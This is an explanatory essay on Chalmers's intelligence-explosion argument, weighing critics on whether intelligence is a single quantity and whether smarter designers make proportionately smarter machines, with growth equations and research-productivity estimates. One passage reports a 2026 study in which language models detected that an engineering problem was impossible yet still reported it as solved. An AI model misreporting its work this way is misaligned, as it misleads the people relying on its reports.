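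Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would be important. This is a good answer to the charge that the conclusion would be trivial, but it does not show that one measure can rank both people and machines very different from them.

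The economist Robin Hanson found the conclusion too weak to be interesting. He argued that average IQ scores have been rising by about three points per decade and culture develops too, so people would eventually reach AI++ without any machines. Chalmers pointed to the time limit, since three points per decade add up to only 90 points in 300 years. That might amount to AI+ but is nowhere near the distance between a mouse and a human. According to Awret, Hanson accepted all three premises. He expected human-level AI more because of long-run economic trends than Good's loop, and he thought forecasters should track the abilities of whole groups instead of the intelligence of single systems.

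Prinz used Bostrom's simulation argument to turn Chalmers's argument against itself. Prinz argued that if superintelligent beings are likely to exist, they will probably run many simulated worlds, and people today are probably living in one. The beings in charge would then destroy this world before its inhabitants became a threat by reaching AI++, so a defeater will occur. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, as scientists leave programs running overnight, and that an unobserved world poses little danger to its creators. Prinz also thought that disease or weapons might wipe out humanity first. Chalmers could accept this, because he claims only what will happen if there are no defeaters.

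Chalmers was disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that the success of his argument depended on it. Awret's summary suggests that one of them, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, at least touched on it by arguing that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the ability to design.

### What Chalmers has said about timing

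In 2010, Chalmers wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but that it was more likely than not before 2100. He therefore mostly expected it after 2040. His tone has changed considerably since then, though he does not seem to have published a new date.

In WashU's *Q&A*, an interview about ChatGPT, Chalmers called such systems the first for which a comparison with human-level intelligence was a serious question, although they still fell short in many ways. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), he considered it reasonable to give a better than 50 per cent chance that, within a decade, language models extended with senses, unified goals and other features would behave about as well as animals we take to be conscious. He gave at least even odds that such systems would be conscious, which put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at 25 per cent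 or more. These figures do not replace his 2010 forecast, because a system could meet this standard and still be far below an average human in intelligence.

In *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?* (Hayes and Chalmers, 2026), a podcast episode hosted by the journalist Chris Hayes, Chalmers recalled thinking as a student that human-level AI might be a hundred years away. He said progress over the past 15 years had been much faster than he expected, and people were now asking whether it could happen within five years. In his view, AI systems were already at least as good as an average human at many things, including mathematics, coding, writing and philosophy, though perhaps not as good as the very best people. On whether they would eventually match or surpass the best humans at many of these things, he said "definitely yes".

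In 2010 Chalmers had named software as the biggest bottleneck, but on the podcast he said that the network behind the 2012 breakthrough resembled much older designs and that the big difference was computing power. This helps explain why events moved faster than he had expected.

On a web page listing his *papers on AI and computation*, Chalmers writes that the argument for an intelligence explosion "holds up pretty well". Its time limits now look much less generous than they did in 2010. Matching an average human at many tasks doesn't make an AI as intelligent as one, and the best models still fail at work that ordinary employees do. But although Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive, he allows only decades after that for AI+. If human-level AI arrived in 2030 and there were still no AI+ in 2080, with no war, ban or shortage to explain the delay, there would be strong reason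 to doubt his second premise.

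## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

To establish that AI+ had arrived, someone would have to judge that a machine was more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Several critics of the singularity doubt that this judgement has a clear meaning. A machine may be far better than any person at algebra but worse than a toddler at picking up a spoon, and it is not obvious how to combine these abilities into a single measure of intelligence.

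In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, *Wired*'s founding executive editor Kevin Kelly called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. If he is right, AI+ and AI++ are meaningless too.

### Ranking unlike minds

Kelly invited readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla. He argued that nobody has evidence for any particular order, because each species has its own mixture of mental abilities. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly compared the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, with fish near the bottom and people at the top. That ladder is also mistaken, because every living species has been evolving for the same three billion years.

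In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each one counts. Any formula for a total intelligence score therefore has a rival that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

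Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in visual perception, while a person scores 60 and 90. With equal weights, the person leads by 75 to 67.5. If mathematics counts three times as much as perception, the machine leads by about 81 to 67.5. The order flips when mathematics carries about 59 per cent of the total weight, and we cannot work out the right weight from any fact about the machine or the person.

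If engineers raise the machine's perception score to 92, it is ahead on both tests, and neither reweighting the tests nor rescaling each one can put the person ahead. So "more intelligent" has a definite meaning when one system is at least as good as another at everything and better at something. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, is close to this kind of comparison. It requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", so it needs a list of domains but no single scale.

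Kelly's conclusion therefore goes too far. His argument does support the weaker claim that many pairs of minds have no definite ranking by intelligence. A machine on its way to superintelligence could spend years neither above nor below people, and during that time the question of whether AI+ had arrived might have no answer.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a machine will ever surpass people at everything. They think people will probably keep some strengths as long as AI works differently from a brain. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make. Their main example is image classifiers. A change too small for people to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and critics have taken such errors as proof that the program understands nothing. But in a 2019 experiment, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found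 that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but psychologists designed those tests for people. Skill at such puzzles may go along with other abilities in humans, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason to assume it does in machines.

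Kelly also argued that no single machine would beat people at everything because engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once. His example was a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. This trade-off applies to designs with the same resources, but a data centre that draws fifty million times as much power as a brain could do every task better than the brain even if it were much less efficient at each one.

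Kelly also asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so the levels increase linearly. Kelly published the reply in The Technium and described this pattern as almost the opposite of an explosion. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 could still hold, because he thought only a few levels separated machines from the human neocortex. But his reply assumes that intelligence can be ranked on a single ladder, which Kelly denies.

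### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell is more interested in why people believe that intelligence lies on a single scale. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) begins with a history of failed forecasts. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be capable of any human work within twenty years, and several car makers promised self-driving cars by 2020. Disappointment has repeatedly led to an "AI winter", a period when funding falls sharply. Mitchell finished her doctorate during one of these in 1990 and was advised not to use the term "artificial intelligence" in job applications. She traces the overconfidence to four mistaken assumptions.

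The first fallacy Mitchell describes is the assumption that narrow AI lies on a continuum with general AI, so that every success is a step toward the goal. People described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as such steps. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened these claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The recurring obstacle on the supposed continuum is common sense, by which she means basic knowledge of objects, causes and other people, and the ability to use it in new situations.

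People also misjudge how hard a task will be for a machine because they go by how hard it is for them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky observed that "easy things are hard". Walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone feels effortless only because human perception and movement evolved over a very long time. The roboticist Hans Moravec called deliberate reasoning a thin veneer on top of this older knowledge of how to perceive and move. Mitchell's example is Go, which researchers at Google DeepMind described as one of "the most challenging of domains". Go is challenging for people, but the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades, which requires acting, language and a sense of what other players are thinking, was much harder for AI.

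Mitchell's third fallacy is describing AI with words for human abilities, which can lead people to believe that it has them. In 1976 Drew McDermott, who later criticised Chalmers's induction, warned AI researchers about such "wishful mnemonics". He thought a programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is likely to believe that it understands, and suggested calling it G0034 instead to see whether the programmer still believed this. Mitchell found the same habit in an IBM executive's claim that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and in the names of tests. After programs outscored people on tests with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their names, headlines announced that computers read better than humans. But on many of these tests, programs could find the right answers through statistical shortcuts, without the skill in the test's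 name.

The fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Any forecast based on when computers will match the brain's calculations per second, including Kurzweil's, depends on this assumption. Mitchell quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said that artificial networks had billions of connections where the brain has trillions, and that he was sure "the hardware people will fix that". She counters with research on embodied cognition, which suggests that people understand many abstract ideas through bodily experience, and that the brain systems for thinking are closely tied to those for sensing and moving. She adds that intelligence also depends on emotions and social life. She therefore doubts Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips, because it assumes that a machine can be brilliant without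 common sense.

Three commentators on Chalmers's article had raised similar points in 2012, stressing understanding, embodiment and culture respectively. Chalmers replied that nothing in his argument equates intelligence with processing information. If a mind needs a body and a culture, engineers can give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. He conceded that this might take more computing. It might also take more time, because the speed of physical events limits how fast a robot can practise in a real kitchen.

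### Chollet and the octopus

François Chollet, who created the widely used deep learning library Keras, also argued that intelligence depends on its situation in his 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". He wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and a human's in being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He added that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence.

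Chollet also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, the mathematical result that no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable world, including all those in which the past is no guide to the future. The real world has patterns, and some methods are better than others at finding them. Yudkowsky illustrated this with rules for predicting a coin:

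- A fixed rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance.
- Laplace's rule learns from experience. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2).
- A person can also notice patterns in the order of the flips.

If the coin lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the fixed rule never improves, while Laplace's rule gives 71/1,002, or about 7 per cent, after 1,000 flips with 70 heads. If the coin repeats heads, tails, tails endlessly, Laplace's rule settles near a one-third chance of heads for every flip, while a person soon predicts each flip correctly. If the true chance of heads is 73 per cent, Laplace's rule catches up with the fixed rule after a couple of hundred flips. Each method on the list does nearly as well as the previous one on the problems that suit the previous one best, and much better on others. This resembles the case of the machine that beats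 a person on both tests. Yudkowsky argued that human intelligence is more general than an octopus's in the same sense, and that this is why people have walked on the Moon.

Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, but Chollet's point about culture is harder to answer. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached a superhuman level at Go in three days by playing against itself, without the recorded games that human masters learn from. He saw no sharp line between this and human civilisation, which also developed without an outside teacher. But Go has fixed rules and every game ends with a clear winner, whereas much of what a culture passes on, such as how to raise a child or run a court, took generations to test.

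Chollet later designed the ARC puzzles, which test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In a 2025 post on Simon Willison's weblog, he describes the first version as the simplest possible test of this kind and says that failing it shows an almost total inability to adapt. According to The Decoder, his new laboratory, Ndea, aims to build AI that can handle entirely new challenges and improve itself through experience. This is consistent with his essay, since a system can improve itself without causing an intelligence explosion, but it assumes that the ability to handle new problems comes in degrees.

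### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers had prepared for this kind of objection in 2010. Many psychologists believe in a general factor of intelligence, called *g*, partly because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Chalmers acknowledged that some researchers regard *g* as a statistical artefact, and that even if *g* is real in people, it may not extend to machines. He therefore restated his argument without the word "intelligence".

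The new version needs two capacities, G and H. G is a self-amplifying capacity, one whose increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming ability is his example. H is something people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. Chalmers makes three assumptions:

1. G is self-amplifying.
2. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
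3. A large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

If all three are true, then absent defeaters, G will explode and H will explode with it. In the original argument, intelligence served as both G and H.

Chalmers distinguishes two ways in which one capacity can track another. G *strictly tracks* H if, for any systems a and b with G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b), so a system with twice the G of another has at least twice the H. G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H, every system with enough G exceeds it. The argument needs G to strictly track G′, the highest G that a system can give to something it creates, but only to loosely track H.

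Suppose people have a G of 1 and can build a machine with a G of 2, so their G′ is 2. The machine has twice their G, so by strict tracking its G′ is at least twice theirs, or at least 4. It can therefore build a machine with a G of 4, which can build one with a G of 8, and the tenth generation of machines has a G of 1,024.

How H changes depends on how closely it follows G. Chalmers imagines that a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G. The relation H = G^⅔ has this property. The table compares it with three other possibilities.

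| Generation | G | H = G (strict) | H = G^⅔ (loose) | H = 1 + log₁₀ G (loose) | H = 10G/(G + 9) (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 25 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 102 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 10,321 | 7.0 | 10.0 |

H grows a hundredfold by the seventh generation under strict tracking and by the tenth with Chalmers's ratio. In the last column, H never passes 10, however good the machines become at programming. If each generation gained 10 per cent instead of doubling, hundredfold growth in H would take 49 generations under strict tracking and 73 with Chalmers's ratio.

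In the logarithmic column, H grows without limit, so it meets the definition of loose tracking. But a hundredfold increase in H requires a G of 10⁹⁹, which takes 329 generations, or more than three centuries at one generation a year. Chalmers's formal conclusion remains valid because it contains no time limit. Anyone who argues that H will explode "within decades" has to show that the link between G and H is much tighter than loose tracking requires.

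Chalmers allows the link between G and H to be weaker in two other respects. It needs to hold only within one type of system, so a few programs that are brilliant in one area but bad at everything else would not refute him. G can also track H′, the capacity to *create* systems with H, instead of H itself. He suggests that a superb designer may be no happier than anyone else but better at creating happy systems. Yudkowsky similarly argued that a person who could not learn to move an octopus's eight arms could still train a program to do it.

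Another question is what counts as an increase in G. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter separates an explosion in speed from one in intelligence. A program that writes the same code twice as fast does twice the work, but it is unclear whether it has become a better programmer. Chalmers agreed that the boundary is hard to draw. He proposed distinguishing running faster from using better algorithms, then stipulating which counts as greater intelligence.

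The restated argument answers Kelly well, because one can ask whether programs are getting better at programming without ranking the squirrel and the dolphin. Measurement is still a problem, since "twice the programming ability" needs a scale just as much as "twice the intelligence" does, and the first assumption is the proportionality thesis applied to G. But instead of objecting that the forecast is meaningless, a critic can now ask whether the other abilities people care about improve as machines get better at designing machines. Evidence can answer that question. Chalmers calls a negative answer a correlation obstacle. He thought a link between G and the capacity to do science was more plausible than one between G and the capacity for happiness.

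### Proofs and coffee mugs

AI's programming ability has risen fast, and its mathematical ability has risen with it. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published that month by a Google team under Oran Kelly, mentions a formal version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It also cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest.

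These results are strong evidence of a link between programming and mathematics, though the two fields are unusually close. The link may come from a training method that suits both, and it may be weaker in fields where computers can't check the answers.

The exam itself tests the opposite end of the range, with 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped into 136 families of four closely related variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another is the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The team tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. With several tries allowed, all five reached 100 per cent across the families. But when a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average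 for the five fell to 85.8 per cent.

Repetition alone explains much of this drop. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, and whose errors are independent, will get four questions in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The choice of questions also lowered the scores. The team built the exam from questions that at least one of five leading or fast models had failed at least once in four tries, and kept only those on which a failure would look absurd. By Chilson and Schwitzgebel's standard, neither errors found this way nor a proof in number theory can settle whether a model has general intelligence.

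Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. A system that can work on the Navier–Stokes problem may still miscount mugs, and the extra reasoning that helps it with mathematics does little to correct the count.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) found uneven performance within a single task. It paired impossible engineering problems with nearly identical solvable ones. A model could detect that a problem was impossible but still report it as solved. Newer models were not consistently more accurate than older ones. On a separate set of 25 solvable problems, GPT-6 Astra solved all of them in every run, while the related GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 in all three runs. Solving problems and honestly reporting that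 a problem has no solution therefore seem to be separate abilities, and progress in the first does not guarantee progress in the second.

The failures of judgement in METR's November tests also suggest that intelligence is not a single quantity, because the models that failed can finish a week's worth of well-defined programming.

The answer to Chalmers's question depends on which capacity is chosen as H. Models' mathematical ability has improved closely in step with their programming ability. Their simple visual perception has lagged behind, though it has also improved, and the best models now answer nearly all such questions correctly at least some of the time. The evidence linking programming ability to judgement in open-ended work is weak.

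None of this can establish loose tracking, which is a claim about machines much more capable than today's. In the table, the column that grows without limit has reached 6.3 after four generations, and the column that stops at 10 has reached 6.4. Someone who measured H at that point would have seen it grow more than sixfold along with G, but could not have told whether it was about to stall. A further problem with the exam is that nobody can score above 100 per cent.

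Machines that lag in one ability might still create separate systems that have it, as Chalmers's H′ allows. A model that miscounts mugs could write and train a better vision program, much as people who are poor at arithmetic built calculators. This approach works best where success is easy to recognise. It is less promising for judgement, because a designer with poor judgement would have trouble telling which of its systems had good judgement.

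### Mitchell's claims five years on

Mitchell's first fallacy has held up only in part. The optimists were right about GPT-3, one of her examples. Developers kept extending the same basic design, and the resulting systems now write programs and help to prove theorems. Deep Blue's chess methods led to nothing comparable. In 2021 it was hard to know whether GPT-3 would lead further than Deep Blue had, so her warning was reasonable. Mitchell also listed, as an example of optimism, a 2008 prediction by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s. Machines have done so at many tasks but not all, and his date now looks much less extravagant than it did in 2021.

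Mitchell's account of the second fallacy has held up better than the headlines might suggest. She listed carrying on a conversation among the things that are easy for people and hardest for machines, which is out of date. But she counted solving complex mathematical problems among the things that are easier for machines. The proofs of 2026 and the miscounted mugs are both consistent with her account.

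Mitchell's warning about words is still sound, but it does not undermine a checked proof, which Lean will accept even if the program that produced it is called G0034. The warning matters more for claims that a model "understands" or "wants" something. In March 2026 she told Benjamin Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that prominent people were describing AI systems as sentient, devious and scheming, and that politicians were making policy on that basis. Plainer words would help there too, but they would not make the behaviour harmless, because a false report that an engineering problem is solved can mislead its reader whether or not the system "schemed".

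Mitchell has become more cautious about whether intelligence requires a body. In 2021 she answered forecasts based on the brain's computing power with a sarcastic "No body needed!" She has since told Riley that she is agnostic on the question, but believes that having a body makes learning more efficient. Systems without bodies have become very good at mathematics and programming, so the strong claim behind her fourth fallacy, that intelligence requires a body, is wrong for those abilities. Her weaker claim about efficiency fits the fact that a child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. The models also learned from text written by people with bodies, so their success does not show that a mind could have reached the same point without any help from bodies.

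In the same interview, Mitchell said that handling new situations requires "world models", internal pictures of how things work, and the ability to draw analogies. She did not think language models had this capacity yet. Eight months later, her view is hard to defend for mathematics, where proving an old conjecture usually requires ideas that nobody has combined before. It is more plausible for the physical world and for the kinds of open-ended research that models still fail at.

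Mitchell also thinks that people are less general than they suppose. She told Riley that human generality comes more from our social embedding than from our individual intelligence. If so, comparing one machine with one person is not quite right, since a mathematician without teachers, books or colleagues would not prove the Riemann hypothesis. This is a good objection to the idea of a single machine growing ever cleverer in isolation, but it does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Thousands of AI agents that share their results might gain generality in the same way. MIRI similarly replied to Chollet that it matters little whether a hundred agents or one does the work, provided that the whole acts coherently.

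## Whether smarter designers make proportionately smarter machines

Thousands of cooperating AI agents would cause an intelligence explosion only if each round of improvement let them make another of about the same size. Chalmers's argument assumes this condition, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If one designer is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can build should also be at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can build.

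Chalmers calls the assumption that smarter designers make proportionately smarter machines the most crucial in his argument, and perhaps the most promising one for opponents to challenge. It would fail if more intelligent systems were no better at design, or if they ran into one of the structural obstacles he describes. He considers diminishing returns the most serious of these.

### Gains that shrink

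Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with gains of 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. The product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches about 1.21, so the machines would never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the system they started from. A steady gain of 10 per cent, which gives a hundredfold rise in 49 generations, would look the same in the first generation.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, made much the same objection as McDermott: if each generation improves by half as much as the last, a system may never more than double its intelligence. Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow.

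The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. Suppose a system starts at 1 and its successors add ½, then ⅓, then ¼, and so on. The total passes 2 after three generations and eventually passes any number. But reaching 10 takes more than 12,000 generations, and reaching 100 takes about 10⁴³, which is far longer than the age of the universe even at one generation a second. Yampolskiy is right that diminishing returns need not impose a ceiling, but a forecast of superintelligence within decades also depends on how fast the gains shrink, and growth this slow would not support it.

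### Turing, teachers and IQ

Chalmers expects a 10 per cent gain in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10 per cent. His example is Alan Turing, who worked out much of the theory behind modern computers. Chalmers suggests that Turing's design ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's, but that it made the difference between "a computer and nothing of importance".

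Thorstad thinks the remark about breakthroughs only restates the thesis, which leaves the Turing example as the only evidence for it. He objects that the example comes from a single moment at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. A sceptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall over the many rounds of improvement that a singularity needs. Thorstad also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer.

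Chalmers could avoid the confusion by referring to design ability throughout, as he does in the version of his argument that does not rely on intelligence. But Turing's machines could not design anything, so they are not examples of a designer passing design ability on to a machine. And if Turing could design a computer when hardly anyone else could, his advantage in design ability was not small.

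A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley offered him a parody of Good's argument. It defines a superteacher as someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thought the parody deserved reflection, but he doubted both that anyone could train the first superteacher and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, because the capacity of the human brain may set a limit. The parody does not refute Good, because engineers can give a machine a larger network and no teacher can do that for a pupil. But it shows that his conclusion needs evidence about machines, since reasoning of the same form leads to a teaching explosion that nobody expects.

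In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 New Yorker essay, the writer Ted Chiang pointed out that plenty of people have an IQ of 130 and some have an IQ of 160, but none of them has found a way to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100. That ought to be easier than raising their own. This is good evidence that high intelligence does not automatically bring the ability to create more of it. It is weaker evidence about software, because engineers can copy a program a thousand times, change each copy slightly and keep the one that scores best, which nobody can do with a living brain.

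Walsh similarly distinguished the ability to do a task from the ability to improve at it. Deep learning had made machines much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself, which still depended on human ingenuity. That was true in 2016, but the barrier has clearly weakened now that language models write and test code, which is a large part of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, whose engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of progress. When the company compared research decisions by people and machines, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat the human researchers 64 per cent of the time.

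### Why ideas get harder to find

Diminishing returns are common in research because people can make each discovery only once and tend to make the easy ones first. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people first catch the fish that bite readily in shallow water, leaving the deeper, shrewder ones.

The pattern appears in different fields. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on pharmaceutical research. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

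The best-known example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that the research productivity behind Moore's law, meaning the growth rate achieved per unit of research effort, fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling on schedule only because the industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold, or roughly 7 per cent a year.

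AI developers have also made some easy gains that they cannot repeat, such as removing duplicated text from their training data and correcting the balance between a network's size and the amount of text it learns from. Thorstad accepts that machines might cope better than people with the growing amount of knowledge a researcher has to master. But he argues that replacing the researchers would not remove the shortage of easy discoveries, because the shortage is a feature of the problem.

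He is right about this, but an intelligence explosion would also multiply the research effort, so the outcome depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder. Assembling eighteen times as many engineers took more than forty years and a great deal of money, whereas a software workforce grows whenever the software becomes cheaper to run.

### The growth equation

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a software version of Good's loop, in which better AI systems expand the effective research workforce that builds their successors. Older technologies have had similar loops. For example, better chips run better tools for designing chips. A loop alone therefore doesn't indicate an explosion, and economists use an equation to work out when it would lead to one.

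Charles Jones published the basic equation in 1995 to describe technology in general, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how later researchers adapted it to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of compute can do, and let *L* be the total research effort.

1. Progress depends on effort and on how much researchers have already found: d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β). Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles progress. The exponent β measures how fast ideas run out.
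2. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as *A* rises. If β is 0.5, it halves each time *A* quadruples.
3. Now let AI do the research. The effort equals the compute available, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software: *L* = *C* × *A*. Software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as many automated researchers on the same machines.
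4. Putting this into the growth rate gives δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β).
5. If compute stays fixed, only the last factor changes. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

This is a version of the proportionality thesis that accounts for time, since percentage gains shrink over time unless λ is at least as large as β. The table shows three cases with λ = 0.6. In each case, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

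| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 7 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Twenty doublings in total | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |

In the first column, growth is hyperbolic and efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years. The equation ignores the minimum time that a cycle of improvement takes. In the last column, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in the first twenty years. A critic who shows that λ is smaller than β has ruled out self-sustaining acceleration, but not a very large gain before progress slows greatly.

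Papers on this subject do not all define *r* the same way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines it as the exponent 1 + λ − β, while other researchers, including Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, define it as the ratio λ/β. Both versions exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values are otherwise not comparable. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the exponent is still 1.2, but the ratio is 3.

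The ratio λ/β, or returns ratio, is easier to measure. When growth is steady, the increase in effort exactly offsets the increase in difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The returns ratio is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

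At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, so the same calculation gives a returns ratio of about five for Moore's law. That is a very high return, even though Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. If research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, the equation would have implied an explosion. Effort grew more slowly because people did the research, and a chip with twice as many transistors does not replace twice as many engineers.

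### Bostrom's recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom used a simpler formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad sets it out, intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If design effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom got hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half the effort for each further unit.

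Chalmers assumed that smarter designers make proportionately smarter machines. He supported this assumption with a rough version of Moore's law, in which a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while the effort stays about the same. Thorstad answers that the effort rose eighteenfold, and that doubling a system's hardware capacity does not double its intelligence.

The eighteenfold rise in research effort per doubling weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad thinks, because Bostrom defined recalcitrance per unit, not per doubling. Over the same period the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold, so the effort needed for each additional transistor fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. Thorstad's point about hardware and intelligence is much stronger. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence did rise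 eighteenfold, and growth would slow under Bostrom's own formula.

Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For instance, an AI might improve quickly by absorbing the Library of Congress, or a single clever insight might complete its software. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress and is not superintelligent, and that the hope for a single insight merely restates what Bostrom needed to show.

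### Estimates for AI software

Researchers have estimated the returns ratio for AI software in several fields. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess in 2024. In 2025, Eth and Davidson compared how fast efficiency doubles in several domains with how fast research inputs grow. That same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the ratio for computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill covered both vision and language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects their results.

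| Estimate | Field | Returns ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several domains | – | 1 to 4 |
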